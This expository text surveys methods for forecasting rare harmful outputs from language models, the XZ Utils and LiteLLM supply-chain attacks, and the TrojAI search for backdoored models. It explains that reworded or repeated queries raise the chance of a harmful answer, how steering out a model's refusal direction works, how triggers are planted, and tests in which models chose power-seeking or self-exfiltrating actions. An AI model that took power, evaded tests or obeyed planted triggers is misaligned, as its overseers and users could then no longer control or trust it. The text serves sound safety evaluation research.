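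Testers can do better in broadly two ways. They can deliberately make failures more common and then correct the count, or they can measure how close the model came to failing on each query and extrapolate. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, extrapolated.

### A straight line through the ten worst queries

Language models usually choose each word at random, using probabilities computed from the query and the words so far. A model may therefore refuse a query 9,999 times and answer it harmfully the next time. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A tester who samples a single answer will almost never see that behaviour, whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a trillion. The elicitation probability distinguishes these cases, so testers can use it much like the near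 misses that Paté-Cornell wants engineers to monitor.

Jones and colleagues start by measuring the elicitation probability p of every test query. They convert each one into a score,

s = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. It is about −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, 0.4 for one half and 4.6 for 99%. The conversion is useful because a straight line through the scores can continue indefinitely without giving a probability above 1.

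The next step is to rank the queries. As with breach sizes, the survival function S(s) gives the share of queries that score above s. Among 1,000 test queries, the highest score has a survival of about 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest about 1 in 100. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of their survival:

ln S(s) = a × s + b

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.

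Now let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. By definition its survival is 1/n, so −ln n = a × Q(n) + b, and therefore

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Inverting the score gives −ln p = e^(−s), so in terms of probabilities this becomes −ln p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a). Since a is negative, −ln p shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold.

Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The corresponding values of −ln p are 13.8 and 9.2, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by 2/3.

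| Number of queries | −ln p | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 0.065 |

Extending the logarithm of p itself in a straight line would have given 1% at 10,000 queries, 100% at 100,000 and an impossible 10,000% at a million.

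Jones and colleagues write ln n − b in the formula for Q(n), but the minus sign doesn't follow from the line above. With that sign, the formula would give 99% for the first row of the table, where the test found one in a million. The minus sign is presumably a misprint. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with a plus sign.

### Why the line might be straight

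The justification comes from the central theorem of extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample, suitably rescaled, follows one of three types of distribution. The Fréchet type arises from power-law tails like those fitted to data breaches. The Weibull type arises when values have a ceiling, as in the 2015 breach model. The Gumbel type covers many distributions in between, including those with exponential tails, which become straight lines on a logarithmic scale.

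Jones and colleagues assume that their scores are of the Gumbel type, by analogy with language model training, where a model's average error on text falls as a power law in the amount of computation. They argue that drawing more queries and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimization, so it may follow a similar law. This analogy makes the assumption plausible but does not prove it.

Even if the assumption is right, the line may not be straight in the range the tester needs. A normal distribution is also of the Gumbel type, but the logarithm of its survival function is curved. The curvature matters less as the test set grows, but Schwarzer and Niekum point out that it may still matter at the sizes people actually use.

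### How well the forecasts did

To test the method on cases where they knew the outcome, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a version of Claude write 100,000 queries about each, all meant to extract harmful information. They computed the probability that the model under test would answer with one particular sentence containing such information. This takes little compute, because a single pass through the model gives the probability of a fixed sentence without sampling.

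The researchers split the queries into separate test sets of 100 to 1,000 and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They used each test set to forecast the highest elicitation probability in the deployment for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models underlying both. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the test-set scores, which is equivalent to a log-normal distribution for −ln p. This baseline extrapolates from typical queries instead of the worst ones.

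The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If this figure and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny. The average absolute error in probability was always below 0.02, and confusing one in a trillion with one in a billion makes little practical difference to a deployment of 90,000 queries.

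Jones and colleagues also used the line to forecast how common dangerous queries are and how likely a deployment is to produce at least one harmful output. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Straight-line method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability for harmful information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
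| Share of queries above a threshold, harmful information | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.0 | 4.1 |

For the second row, they asked what share of queries have an elicitation probability above a threshold between 10% and 90%. They considered only cases where that share was so small that the test set would not be expected to include such a query. To find the share, one reads the line in the other direction, starting from the elicitation probability. In the invented example, an elicitation probability of one half corresponds to about one query in 2.4 billion.

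The same example shows how sensitive such a number is. If the value for the worst query in 1,000 had been about three times higher, at 10^−3.5, the answer would be one query in 36 million, compared with one in 2.5 trillion if the value had been three times lower. The ten highest scores cover only a tenfold range of rarity, so a small error in the slope grows quickly when the line is extended far beyond them.

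The chance of at least one harmful output can be high even if no single query is especially dangerous. Suppose users send 100,000 queries, each with an elicitation probability of 1 in 20,000. Testing any one of them a hundred times would probably reveal no problem, but the deployment would produce about five harmful outputs, and the chance of at least one is above 99%. Jones and colleagues conclude that in their set-up, an adversary can make the probability of getting harmful information as high as they want by continuing to ask.

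These experiments tested for a fixed sentence, but a model can give away the same information in many other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 10,000 queries per setting and at least 100 sampled answers to each, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a key word. The forecast of the worst query was off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst deployment query would be no worse than the worst test query. The method also predicted the rise in three out of four cases where the elicitation probability stayed below one half in testing but rose above it in deployment.

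### Forecasting power-seeking choices

The last row of the table concerns users who are not trying to cause harm. Developers who build a product on a language model usually give the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, such as to act as a sales assistant or a medical adviser. Some instructions could make the model more likely to misbehave. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under them. Each question offered two actions, one of which would gain power for the model, keep it running against its operators' wishes or move its own data elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model picked that action.

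The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the log-normal baseline. But many of these were easy cases, in which some system prompt in the test set had already produced the bad choice. When no system prompt in the test set had pushed the probability above one half, the error was 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline, a much smaller advantage. When Jones and colleagues combined the answers to ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well.

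The results are better evidence about the forecasting method than about Claude's ambitions. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model that picks option A in a quiz may act differently when it has real tools and a long task. Still, the results show that a straight-line forecast can work for a behaviour that no attacker is trying to provoke.

### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

The straight-line method needs an accurate elicitation probability for each test query, and estimating one by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found a way that takes less. They first showed how much testing a single answer per query can miss. They took 313 harmful queries from a standard test set, without any tricks for getting around safeguards, and put each one to five models trained to refuse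 such requests. For each query, they recorded the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable next word, then sampled 10,000 random answers.

| Model | Queries answered harmfully at first | Queries with a harmful answer within 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

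For Llama-3.1-8B, 1.6% is five queries and 74.0% is more than 230. Some of the increase could come from errors by the judge, another language model that decided which answers were harmful. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of queries even if the model never gave a harmful one. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge makes fewer mistakes than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but Angell and colleagues list the judge as a source of error.

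Testers can estimate small probabilities by importance sampling, which makes the rare event common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer with probability 1 in 100,000, and a tester builds an altered copy that gives the same answer with probability 1 in 5. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 100 will be the harmful one. The tester weights each of these by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the copy's, which is 0.00001 / 0.2, or 0.00005. Adding up the 100 weights and dividing by 500 gives 0.00001, the original model's probability. With plain sampling from the original model, the tester would need about 300,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing the harmful one at least once.

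Angell and colleagues make the copy using activation steering. A model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text, and researchers can find a direction in these numbers associated with refusing. Partly removing that direction makes the model more willing to answer. But if the copy differs too much from the original, it produces harmful answers that the original would almost never give, and may miss the ones the original would give. The estimate then depends on a few answers with very large weights. To limit this difference, they also blend the copy with the original model, or let the copy write only the first few words before the original continues. They choose the settings using a tenth of the queries.

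The method matched estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. However, the plain estimates used to check it came from 10,000 samples per query, so they provide very little evidence about anything much rarer than 1 in 10,000. Some of the published estimates are as low as five in a trillion, and no experiment in the paper could test whether estimates that low are correct.

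The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers. Outsiders can get these for downloadable models such as Llama, but for most commercial models only the developer can use the method. A developer could still use it to measure the probability of any harmful answer, whereas the main experiments by Jones and colleagues measured the probability of a single sentence.

### Which errors a tester can afford

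Wu and Hilton had already used importance sampling in 2024, but on the queries instead of the answers. Their models always picked the most probable next word, so only the choice of query was random. They asked how often a random string of text would make each of three very small language models produce a given word. They ran more than 4 billion random strings through each model and found words with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

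Importance sampling did best. It beat a method that recorded the model's activations on ordinary inputs, split each recording in two and recombined the halves as if they were independent. Recombining turns 65,000 recordings into more than 4 billion artificial ones. Wu and Hilton were still interested in this second method because importance sampling has to find an actual failure. If the search finds none, the estimate is zero, as with plain testing. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambling function that nobody can feasibly run backwards. A search could not feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but we can work out that output's probability by treating the outputs as random.

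*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) criticizes how Wu and Hilton compared the methods. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule is undefined when an estimate is zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. In practice, a tester would not have those probabilities, since the purpose of the methods is to estimate them. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the tester choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

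Which method ranks first can depend on how heavily underestimates count relative to overestimates. Parulekar and Liu developed a method that approaches the rare event in steps, multiplying together the chances of reaching each step from the one before. When both kinds of error counted about equally, it beat the recombination method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the other. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method could come out ahead, because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a model might therefore prefer the recombination method, while one choosing which of fifty warnings to investigate would want the less biased estimate.

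### A test on real prompts

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues used queries from one generator with one set of instructions. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the straight-line method on real users' prompts from a public collection called WildChat. They picked prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

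In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050 others. The forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, although the deployment set was only about eight times as large as the test set. Jones and colleagues had extrapolated to deployment sets up to 900 times as large.

Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast error into parts, one of which is noise that makes the forecast too high on average. The method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as if about one query in 1,000 exceeded it, but the average on a logarithmic scale is closer to one in 1,800. The top scores are rarer than the method assumes, so its line climbs too fast. This probably helps explain why only 34% of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low.

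Another part of the error comes from the shape of the tail. The forecast will be too low if the scores of the worst queries rise faster than a straight line, and too high if they rise more slowly. Finally, the deployment may contain a kind of query that the test set lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example around a game in which a model must keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were optimized attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The line fitted to the ordinary prompts gave little idea of what these attacks could do.

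A better forecasting formula can't fix this if the ordinary prompts carry little information about the rare ones. So Schwarzer and Niekum retrained the model to make its worst cases easier to forecast. In the password game, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 on passwords not used in training. On the toxic WildChat prompts, where they tried to change the model as little as possible, the error fell by a factor of 3.2.

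A model's failures can also become more predictable because the model fails more often. When Schwarzer and Niekum removed the safeguards from their training method, the forecast error still fell, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. Their main version therefore discards any adjustment that would directly raise a risk score. They also checked whether the model had learned to reveal the password later in its reply, where the score would not detect it. In 8,064 sampled replies, the original model revealed the password 388 times and the retrained one never did.

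### When users change their queries

All these forecasts, like the 3/n bound, assume that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and leave changes in that distribution for later work. They hope that past queries will often be representative of future ones, so that a developer can build a test set from earlier usage or a small trial release.

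The assumption matters because a model has no single failure rate. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, using artificial prompts they generated from a second model's vocabulary. The estimates varied substantially with the choice of second model, so the researchers present them as a way to compare models under fixed conditions and warn against reading them as rates in actual use.

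Small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of their harmful queries in 25 ways each, without trying to get around any safeguards. The new versions meant nearly the same thing, but they often shifted that probability by several orders of magnitude. For one query to Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about one in 8 million to 28%. That was the worst of 25 versions, and a typical rewording does much less. But a user who rewords a query after a refusal is doing the same search. Over 100 ordinary samples per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original queries and to 61% of their most harmful rewordings.

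They also used the reworded queries to test a forecast. From 30% of the 7,725 versions, they accurately predicted the probability that the riskiest query in a sample of the rest would exceed a given risk. However, they split the versions at random, so nearly every original question had versions on both sides. The result shows that a tester can predict the effect of new wordings of familiar questions, which is easier than predicting the effect of new questions. They used the measured risks directly, without fitting a line, so their forecast could not have assigned any probability to a query riskier than the riskiest one tested.

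Schwarzer and Niekum took the test prompts in the password game only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the other families. This raised the squared error of the original model's forecast from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that two distributions of queries can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases if the deployment is large enough. So a developer can't show that the forecast still holds just by checking that this month's queries look like last month's.

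People who want harmful answers have a reason to change the mix of queries a model receives. Suppose that a certain way of phrasing a request makes up 1 in 10,000 queries and gets a harmful answer 20% of the time. A test of 1,000 random queries has a 90% chance of not including it. A million queries in deployment will include it about 100 times, producing about 20 harmful answers. If somebody then posts the phrasing online and it grows to 1 in 100 queries, the next million will produce about 2,000. Neither the model nor the forecast from the original test would have changed. A planted trigger is even harder to forecast, because the attacker may be the only person who ever sends it.

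One response is to search for failures directly, as security testers do when they optimize a query until the model misbehaves. This search does not depend on what users usually send. But as Jones and colleagues note, it may turn up queries so strange that no user would send them, or miss kinds of failure the tester was not looking for. The tester also can't estimate how often failures occur without correcting for how the search chose queries, as importance sampling does.

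Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution so broad that it gives at least some probability to every query a model could receive. They have in mind a model that behaves well only while it detects signs of a test. A failure could matter even if its probability under such a distribution were extremely small, so the method would have to estimate probabilities far below one in a billion, and do so for whole courses of action instead of single words.

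Jones and colleagues propose a more immediate remedy: continuing to measure after release. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability among the queries users are sending and refit the line as those queries change. This would shorten the extrapolation and detect a new phrasing as it spread, though some of its first users would already have received harmful answers.

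## The XZ Utils backdoor of 2024

In March 2024, a software engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free set of programs for compressing files. The xz format is present in nearly every distribution (packaged version) of the Linux operating system, according to Red Hat's *Urgent security alert* (2024). Like the backdoors in machine learning models, this one had a trigger. It acted only for someone who connected with a secret key that the attacker held, so ordinary testing would almost never have set it off. Investigators have since reconstructed the attack almost day by day, which makes it possible to ask what people could have known at each point.

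### How the attacker gained control

XZ Utils is open source, so anyone can read the code and propose changes, but only its maintainers can accept them. For years its only maintainer was Lasse Collin, who worked on it as an unpaid hobby. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent him a first, harmless change on 29 October 2021. In the spring of 2022, "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens" began complaining on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow, and urged him to hand over control. Collin answered that he had long-term health problems and that Tan might take on a bigger role. The attacker probably invented both complainers, since their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data.

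By the end of December 2022, 14 months after the first message, Tan could change the code directly. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, examined 1,020 code changes and 307 mailing-list messages. They found that Tan mainly contributed code in 2022 and did most of the maintenance in 2023, including dull jobs such as handling translations. Most of this work was useful, and the early contributions look innocent even in hindsight.

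Other organisations trusted Tan because Collin did. Google runs a free service that automatically tests important open-source software for bugs. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) describes how Tan asked Google to stop testing a feature that the backdoor later relied on. Google approved the request quickly because the service's records listed Tan as a contact for the project.

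### What the backdoor allowed and how Freund found it

Tan released the first version with the backdoor, 5.6.0, on 24 February 2024 and a revised one, 5.6.1, on 9 March. Although XZ Utils doesn't handle logins, several Linux distributions indirectly connect it to OpenSSH, the standard program for controlling a server remotely. On an affected server, the holder of the key could run any command with full administrator rights without logging in.

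Few servers received the backdoor. Freund, who disclosed the attack in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), reported that the two compromised versions had mostly reached pre-release distributions. Red Hat found them in test versions of Fedora, its community distribution, but not in any version of the product it sells to companies. In *Reported Supply Chain Compromise Affecting XZ Utils Data Compression Library, CVE-2024-3094* (2024), the US cybersecurity agency CISA advised users to return to an uncompromised version such as 5.4.6. But Collin had built his last release, 5.4.1, in January 2023, so Tan presumably built 5.4.6 too.

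Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor while comparing the speed of two versions of PostgreSQL, which required an otherwise idle machine. Strangers' programs were trying to log in to it, as they do to most machines on the internet, and he noticed that each failed attempt used a surprising amount of processor time. He then remembered an odd warning from a memory-checking tool a few weeks earlier. Popular accounts say that he first noticed slow logins, but on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024), Freund explained that he measured the delay only after he had become suspicious. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He alerted the Linux distributions privately on 28 March, 33 days after the first backdoored release, and the public the next day.

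How much damage he prevented is uncertain. Schneier (2024), in *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened*, expected that the backdoor would have been orders of magnitude worse than the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. In that attack, Russia planted a backdoor that affected 14,000 networks. One expert told the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, that compromising a basic component of this kind opens backdoors in hundreds of millions of devices. These are estimates of how many machines would have been exposed, and the number of actual break-ins would have depended on how often the attacker dared to use the key.

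### What people could have foreseen

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they get from someone else. The idea was at least forty years old by 2024. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described altering a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, so that it added a secret password to the login program. The compiler also put the same alterations into every new copy of itself, so the source code of both programs looked clean. Thompson concluded that you cannot trust code you did not entirely write yourself, however carefully you check the source. He credited the idea to an older Air Force review of Multics, an early operating system.

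Similar attacks had also happened before. In the SolarWinds attack, attackers planted a backdoor in an official update. The event-stream case was even closer to XZ. Event-stream is a JavaScript library that its author handed over to a helpful stranger in 2018, and code for stealing cryptocurrency was then added to it. The XZ timeline describes the 2024 attack as apparently the first serious one known on widely used open-source software. Given event-stream, that is true only if "serious" refers to the scale of the possible harm.

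The target was harder to predict than the kind of attack, but perhaps not as hard as it seems. Przymus and Durieux think the attacker probably chose XZ Utils because it could reach OpenSSH and had a single developer and a small community. Freund estimated on the podcast that only about ten projects gave access to so many machines. An analyst in 2021 could have listed those projects and ranked the ones with one unpaid maintainer first. Similarly, a list of the largest databases would have given a better limit on the size of data breaches than a fitted curve. However, *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, an April 2024 article on the Linux news site LWN, argues that an attacker without this route would have taken one of many others.

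The developers of systemd, the program that starts and manages services on most Linux systems, nearly stopped the attack without foreseeing it. XZ Utils reached OpenSSH through systemd, and the developers were already removing systemd's connections to software it did not need. On 29 February, five days after the first backdoored release, one of them proposed cutting the connection to XZ Utils, which would apparently have defeated the backdoor. A security researcher has speculated that Tan knew this was coming and hurried. Taleb's advice to reduce exposure instead of improving the forecast would have worked well here.

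Nobody had good grounds to single out Tan. Freund considers pressure to give up control a big warning sign, but also says that maintainers get guilt-inducing emails all the time. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 aspiring maintainers is hostile, and that pressure campaigns accompany all of the hostile ones and 1 in 50 of the honest ones. If there is a campaign, the probability that the volunteer is hostile is still only about 1 in 200. That would justify having a second person check the volunteer's work, but hardly turning away someone who had been excellent for a year. The date of the attack was even less predictable, since the attacker chose it.

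In Aven's terms, the backdoor was no surprise to the attacker, although its discovery may have been. Security researchers knew about this kind of attack, but this particular backdoor was an unknown known to them, because only the attacker knew about it. It would also have been an unknown known to any administrators who would have installed it in a routine update and had never heard of supply-chain attacks. Administrators who had heard of them would have judged such an event too improbable to matter. That judgement was sensible for any single update, because refusing updates means missing fixes for known flaws.

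### Whether the discovery was luck

On the day of the announcement, Freund wrote in a comment that his discovery "Really required a lot of coincidences" (*A backdoor in xz*, 2024). If he had been running a web browser, he would probably have missed the extra processor use. He had also switched off a feature that briefly speeds up the processor, so the bursts of activity lasted longer and were easier to see.

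Red Hat said the episode showed the strength of the open-source community. Schneier called the outcome extraordinarily lucky, but also argued that an engineer found the problem in time because the code was open. The LWN article supports both views, since a community with curious developers and the tools to investigate strange behaviour is more likely to get lucky.

The discovery of a backdoor can be likely even if it is a fluke for the person who makes it. Suppose that 10,000 developers use pre-release software, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing the backdoor and pursuing it before it spreads. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%. But this chance depends on how carefully the attacker worked. If Tan had removed the delay and made each developer ten times less likely to notice the backdoor, it would have fallen to about 10%.

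The calculation also assumes that each developer's chance of noticing the backdoor is independent of the others', but the record suggests it was not. From 4 March, people testing Red Hat's distributions saw memory errors that came from the backdoor. Tan published a misleading explanation and a supposed fix, then quietly repaired the backdoor itself. Freund was therefore not the only person to come across a symptom, which supports the optimists. But a trusted maintainer can reassure all the other observers at once, in which case ten thousand of them may be little more likely to expose a backdoor than one.

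Open code probably helped more with the investigation than with raising the first suspicion. Anyone can see that a program is using too much processor time, even if its code is closed. With open code, Freund, who says he is not a security researcher, could also trace the activity to a particular library, compare the released package with the public source and post his findings for others to check.

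We cannot infer from one discovery what share of backdoors people find, because nobody can count those still hidden. Freund says developers have caught a few other attempts over the years, at an earlier stage. On the same podcast, the security researcher Thomas Roccia wondered how many had gone undetected.

### What changed, and the attacks on LiteLLM

Debian, one of the affected distributions, withdrew the new version on the day Freund reported the backdoor. Arch Linux, another distribution, started building XZ Utils from the public source instead of the release package, because an essential part of the backdoor was only in the package. Collin reviewed the code and issued clean releases on 29 May, as he records in *xz backdoor* (2024). But in August 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *XZ Utils backdoor*, the security firm Binarly found that several ready-made Debian systems on a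 public download site still contained the backdoor. Debian's developers declined to remove them, calling them historical artifacts.

Preventing the next attack is harder. Lins and colleagues discuss requiring a second person to approve every change, verifying maintainers' identities, paying them, and recording every release in a public log. They acknowledge that attackers can steal an identity or bribe its owner. They also think useful work alone should not be enough to become a maintainer, because a determined group can easily do more of it than any single volunteer.

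AI models may help check releases. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5 summarized the differences between a clean version of XZ Utils and the backdoored 5.6.0 and correctly judged the update malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini judged the update harmless when it worked from its own summaries. The test took place after the attack was discovered, and GPT-5 may have read about the attack in training. The test also doesn't show how many harmless updates the method would flag, which matters because almost all updates are harmless.

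In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a library that lets applications switch between language models from different companies. The library had more than 95 million downloads a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026). The attackers stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets from the computers that ran it, but did not tamper with the models.

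Unlike the XZ attacker, the criminal group TeamPCP did not spend years earning trust. Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise* (2026) traces its attack to a stolen access token for Trivy, a program that many developers use to scan their software for security flaws. On 19 March the group used the token to plant code in Trivy that collected more credentials. It released two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March and malicious versions of Telnyx, a communications library, on 27 March. Trivy's owner had known of an earlier break-in since 1 March and had replaced its credentials, but not all at once. The company explained in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) that the attackers could have used a credential that still worked to steal the new ones.

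The LWN article had predicted that the next attack would look different. The LiteLLM compromise did use different methods, but it resembled the XZ Utils attack in two ways. First, ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that the malicious code was in the released packages but not in the public source. Arch had closed this gap for XZ Utils, but it was still open elsewhere two years later. Second, the first person to raise the alarm was again not looking for a backdoor. Callum McMahon, a research scientist, raised it after the malicious code badly disrupted his computer.

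Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October 2026. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* that the new malicious version also stole credentials. Arghire (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* that the attackers used compromised access tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them. Requiring approval for each change offers little protection against an attacker who can also give the approval. After the March attack, anyone could easily have named LiteLLM in April as a likely target for another theft of credentials. That forecast would have proved right within seven months, but the second attack still succeeded.

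## The TrojAI programme's search for backdoored models

Random testing reveals very little about a planted trigger. Suppose an attacker has trained a language model to misbehave only when a query contains one particular string of ten characters, each a digit or an upper- or lower-case letter. With 62 options for each character, there are 62^10 possible strings, or about 8.4 × 10^17. A tester who sent a billion queries a day, each containing one string, would need about 2.3 million years to try them all. Fitting a thousand overlapping strings into each query would still take about 2,300 years.

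After a billion clean tests, the 3/n bound on the failure rate is very low, but it applies only to random queries, and the attacker doesn't pick queries at random. Extrapolating from the worst test queries may not help either, because a query with nine of the trigger's ten characters right may get an ordinary answer. According to TrojAI's online guide, attackers need rare triggers because one that turned up in test data or everyday use would reveal the backdoor. In one of the guide's examples, a certain symbol on a person makes an object detector report a teddy bear.

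TrojAI, short for Trojans in Artificial Intelligence, therefore looked for ways to examine the model itself.

### How the programme tested detectors

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started it in 2020. The programme addressed cases in which a buyer receives a finished model from a supplier and cannot inspect the training data. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., January 2026), describes the results.

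A test team led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. For each round of the contest, the team published some models with labels and kept the rest, along with their triggers, on NIST's computers. Research groups submitted their detectors as software packages, and NIST ran these offline on the hidden models so that the researchers could not examine them by hand.

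The first rounds, in 2020, used traffic-sign classifiers. Later rounds used models that answer questions, find objects in photographs, play simple games or recognise malware. The programme added large language models in April 2024, because Meta did not release the first suitable one until February 2023, four years after TrojAI was announced. They account for 194 of the 19,264 models.

The test team made the triggers more complicated over time. A coloured shape might work only on one kind of sign, only in the sign's lower left corner or only in red. Other triggers changed the colours of the whole picture, like a photo filter. To make a shape work only on stop signs, the team also put it on other signs in the training data and left those signs correctly labelled.

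A detector gives each model a probability of having a backdoor. The programme's main score, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. At first the programme used cross-entropy, the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. A detector that answers 50% every time scores 0.69, but −ln q for a single confident mistake can be far higher.

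A detector can do much better on one score than on the other. In the image round of August 2020, one detector from Indiana University had a ROC-AUC of 0.71 and a cross-entropy of 6.19. It ranked the models better than chance, but its probabilities scored much worse than a constant guess of 50% would have. The programme switched to ROC-AUC because the research groups were spending so much time adjusting their probabilities. The switch made detectors easier to compare, but a buyer deciding whether to accept a single model needs a well-calibrated probability.

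### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for traces of a backdoor in a model's parameters without running the model. A simple version uses only the last layer of an image classifier, where each category has its own row of numbers. If a trigger makes the model label every kind of picture "speed limit", that category must respond to a much wider range of features than the others, and its row accumulates positive numbers. A group at the University of California, San Diego, added up each row and ran a standard outlier test on the totals.

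Other groups used machine learning to find signs of a backdoor. They calculated statistics for the layers of each published model, such as the mean, the largest value and the spread, and trained a small classifier on these statistics to separate the clean models from the backdoored ones. To check a new model, they calculated the same statistics and used the classifier to estimate the probability that the model was backdoored.

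This worked very well in some rounds. A detector from the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on models that recognise malicious PDF files, and it checked all of them in about ten minutes. It reached 0.95 on question-answering models but only 0.75 on object detectors.

The units in a layer can be reordered without affecting what the model computes, so equivalent models may have their numbers in different orders. Sorting the numbers before comparing models removes this difference. For one set of image classifiers trained from random starting points, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. But sorting also discards the numbers' positions, which are informative when all the models started as copies of the same public model. For one group of such models, sorting lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80.

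Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis becomes much less effective on large, complex models. When a small network needs most of its parameters for its ordinary task, adding a backdoor changes some of them noticeably. In a large network, many tiny changes can create the same backdoor. In one experiment that kept the data and type of trigger the same, detection got worse as the models grew, although the researchers warned that other differences between the models may have contributed.

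A large model also yields more statistics, so learning which ones matter takes more examples. The first image round published 1,000 models to learn from, but the first round with large language models published 12. Even when the method correctly flags a model, it doesn't produce a trigger that the buyer could test or show to the supplier.

### Trigger inversion

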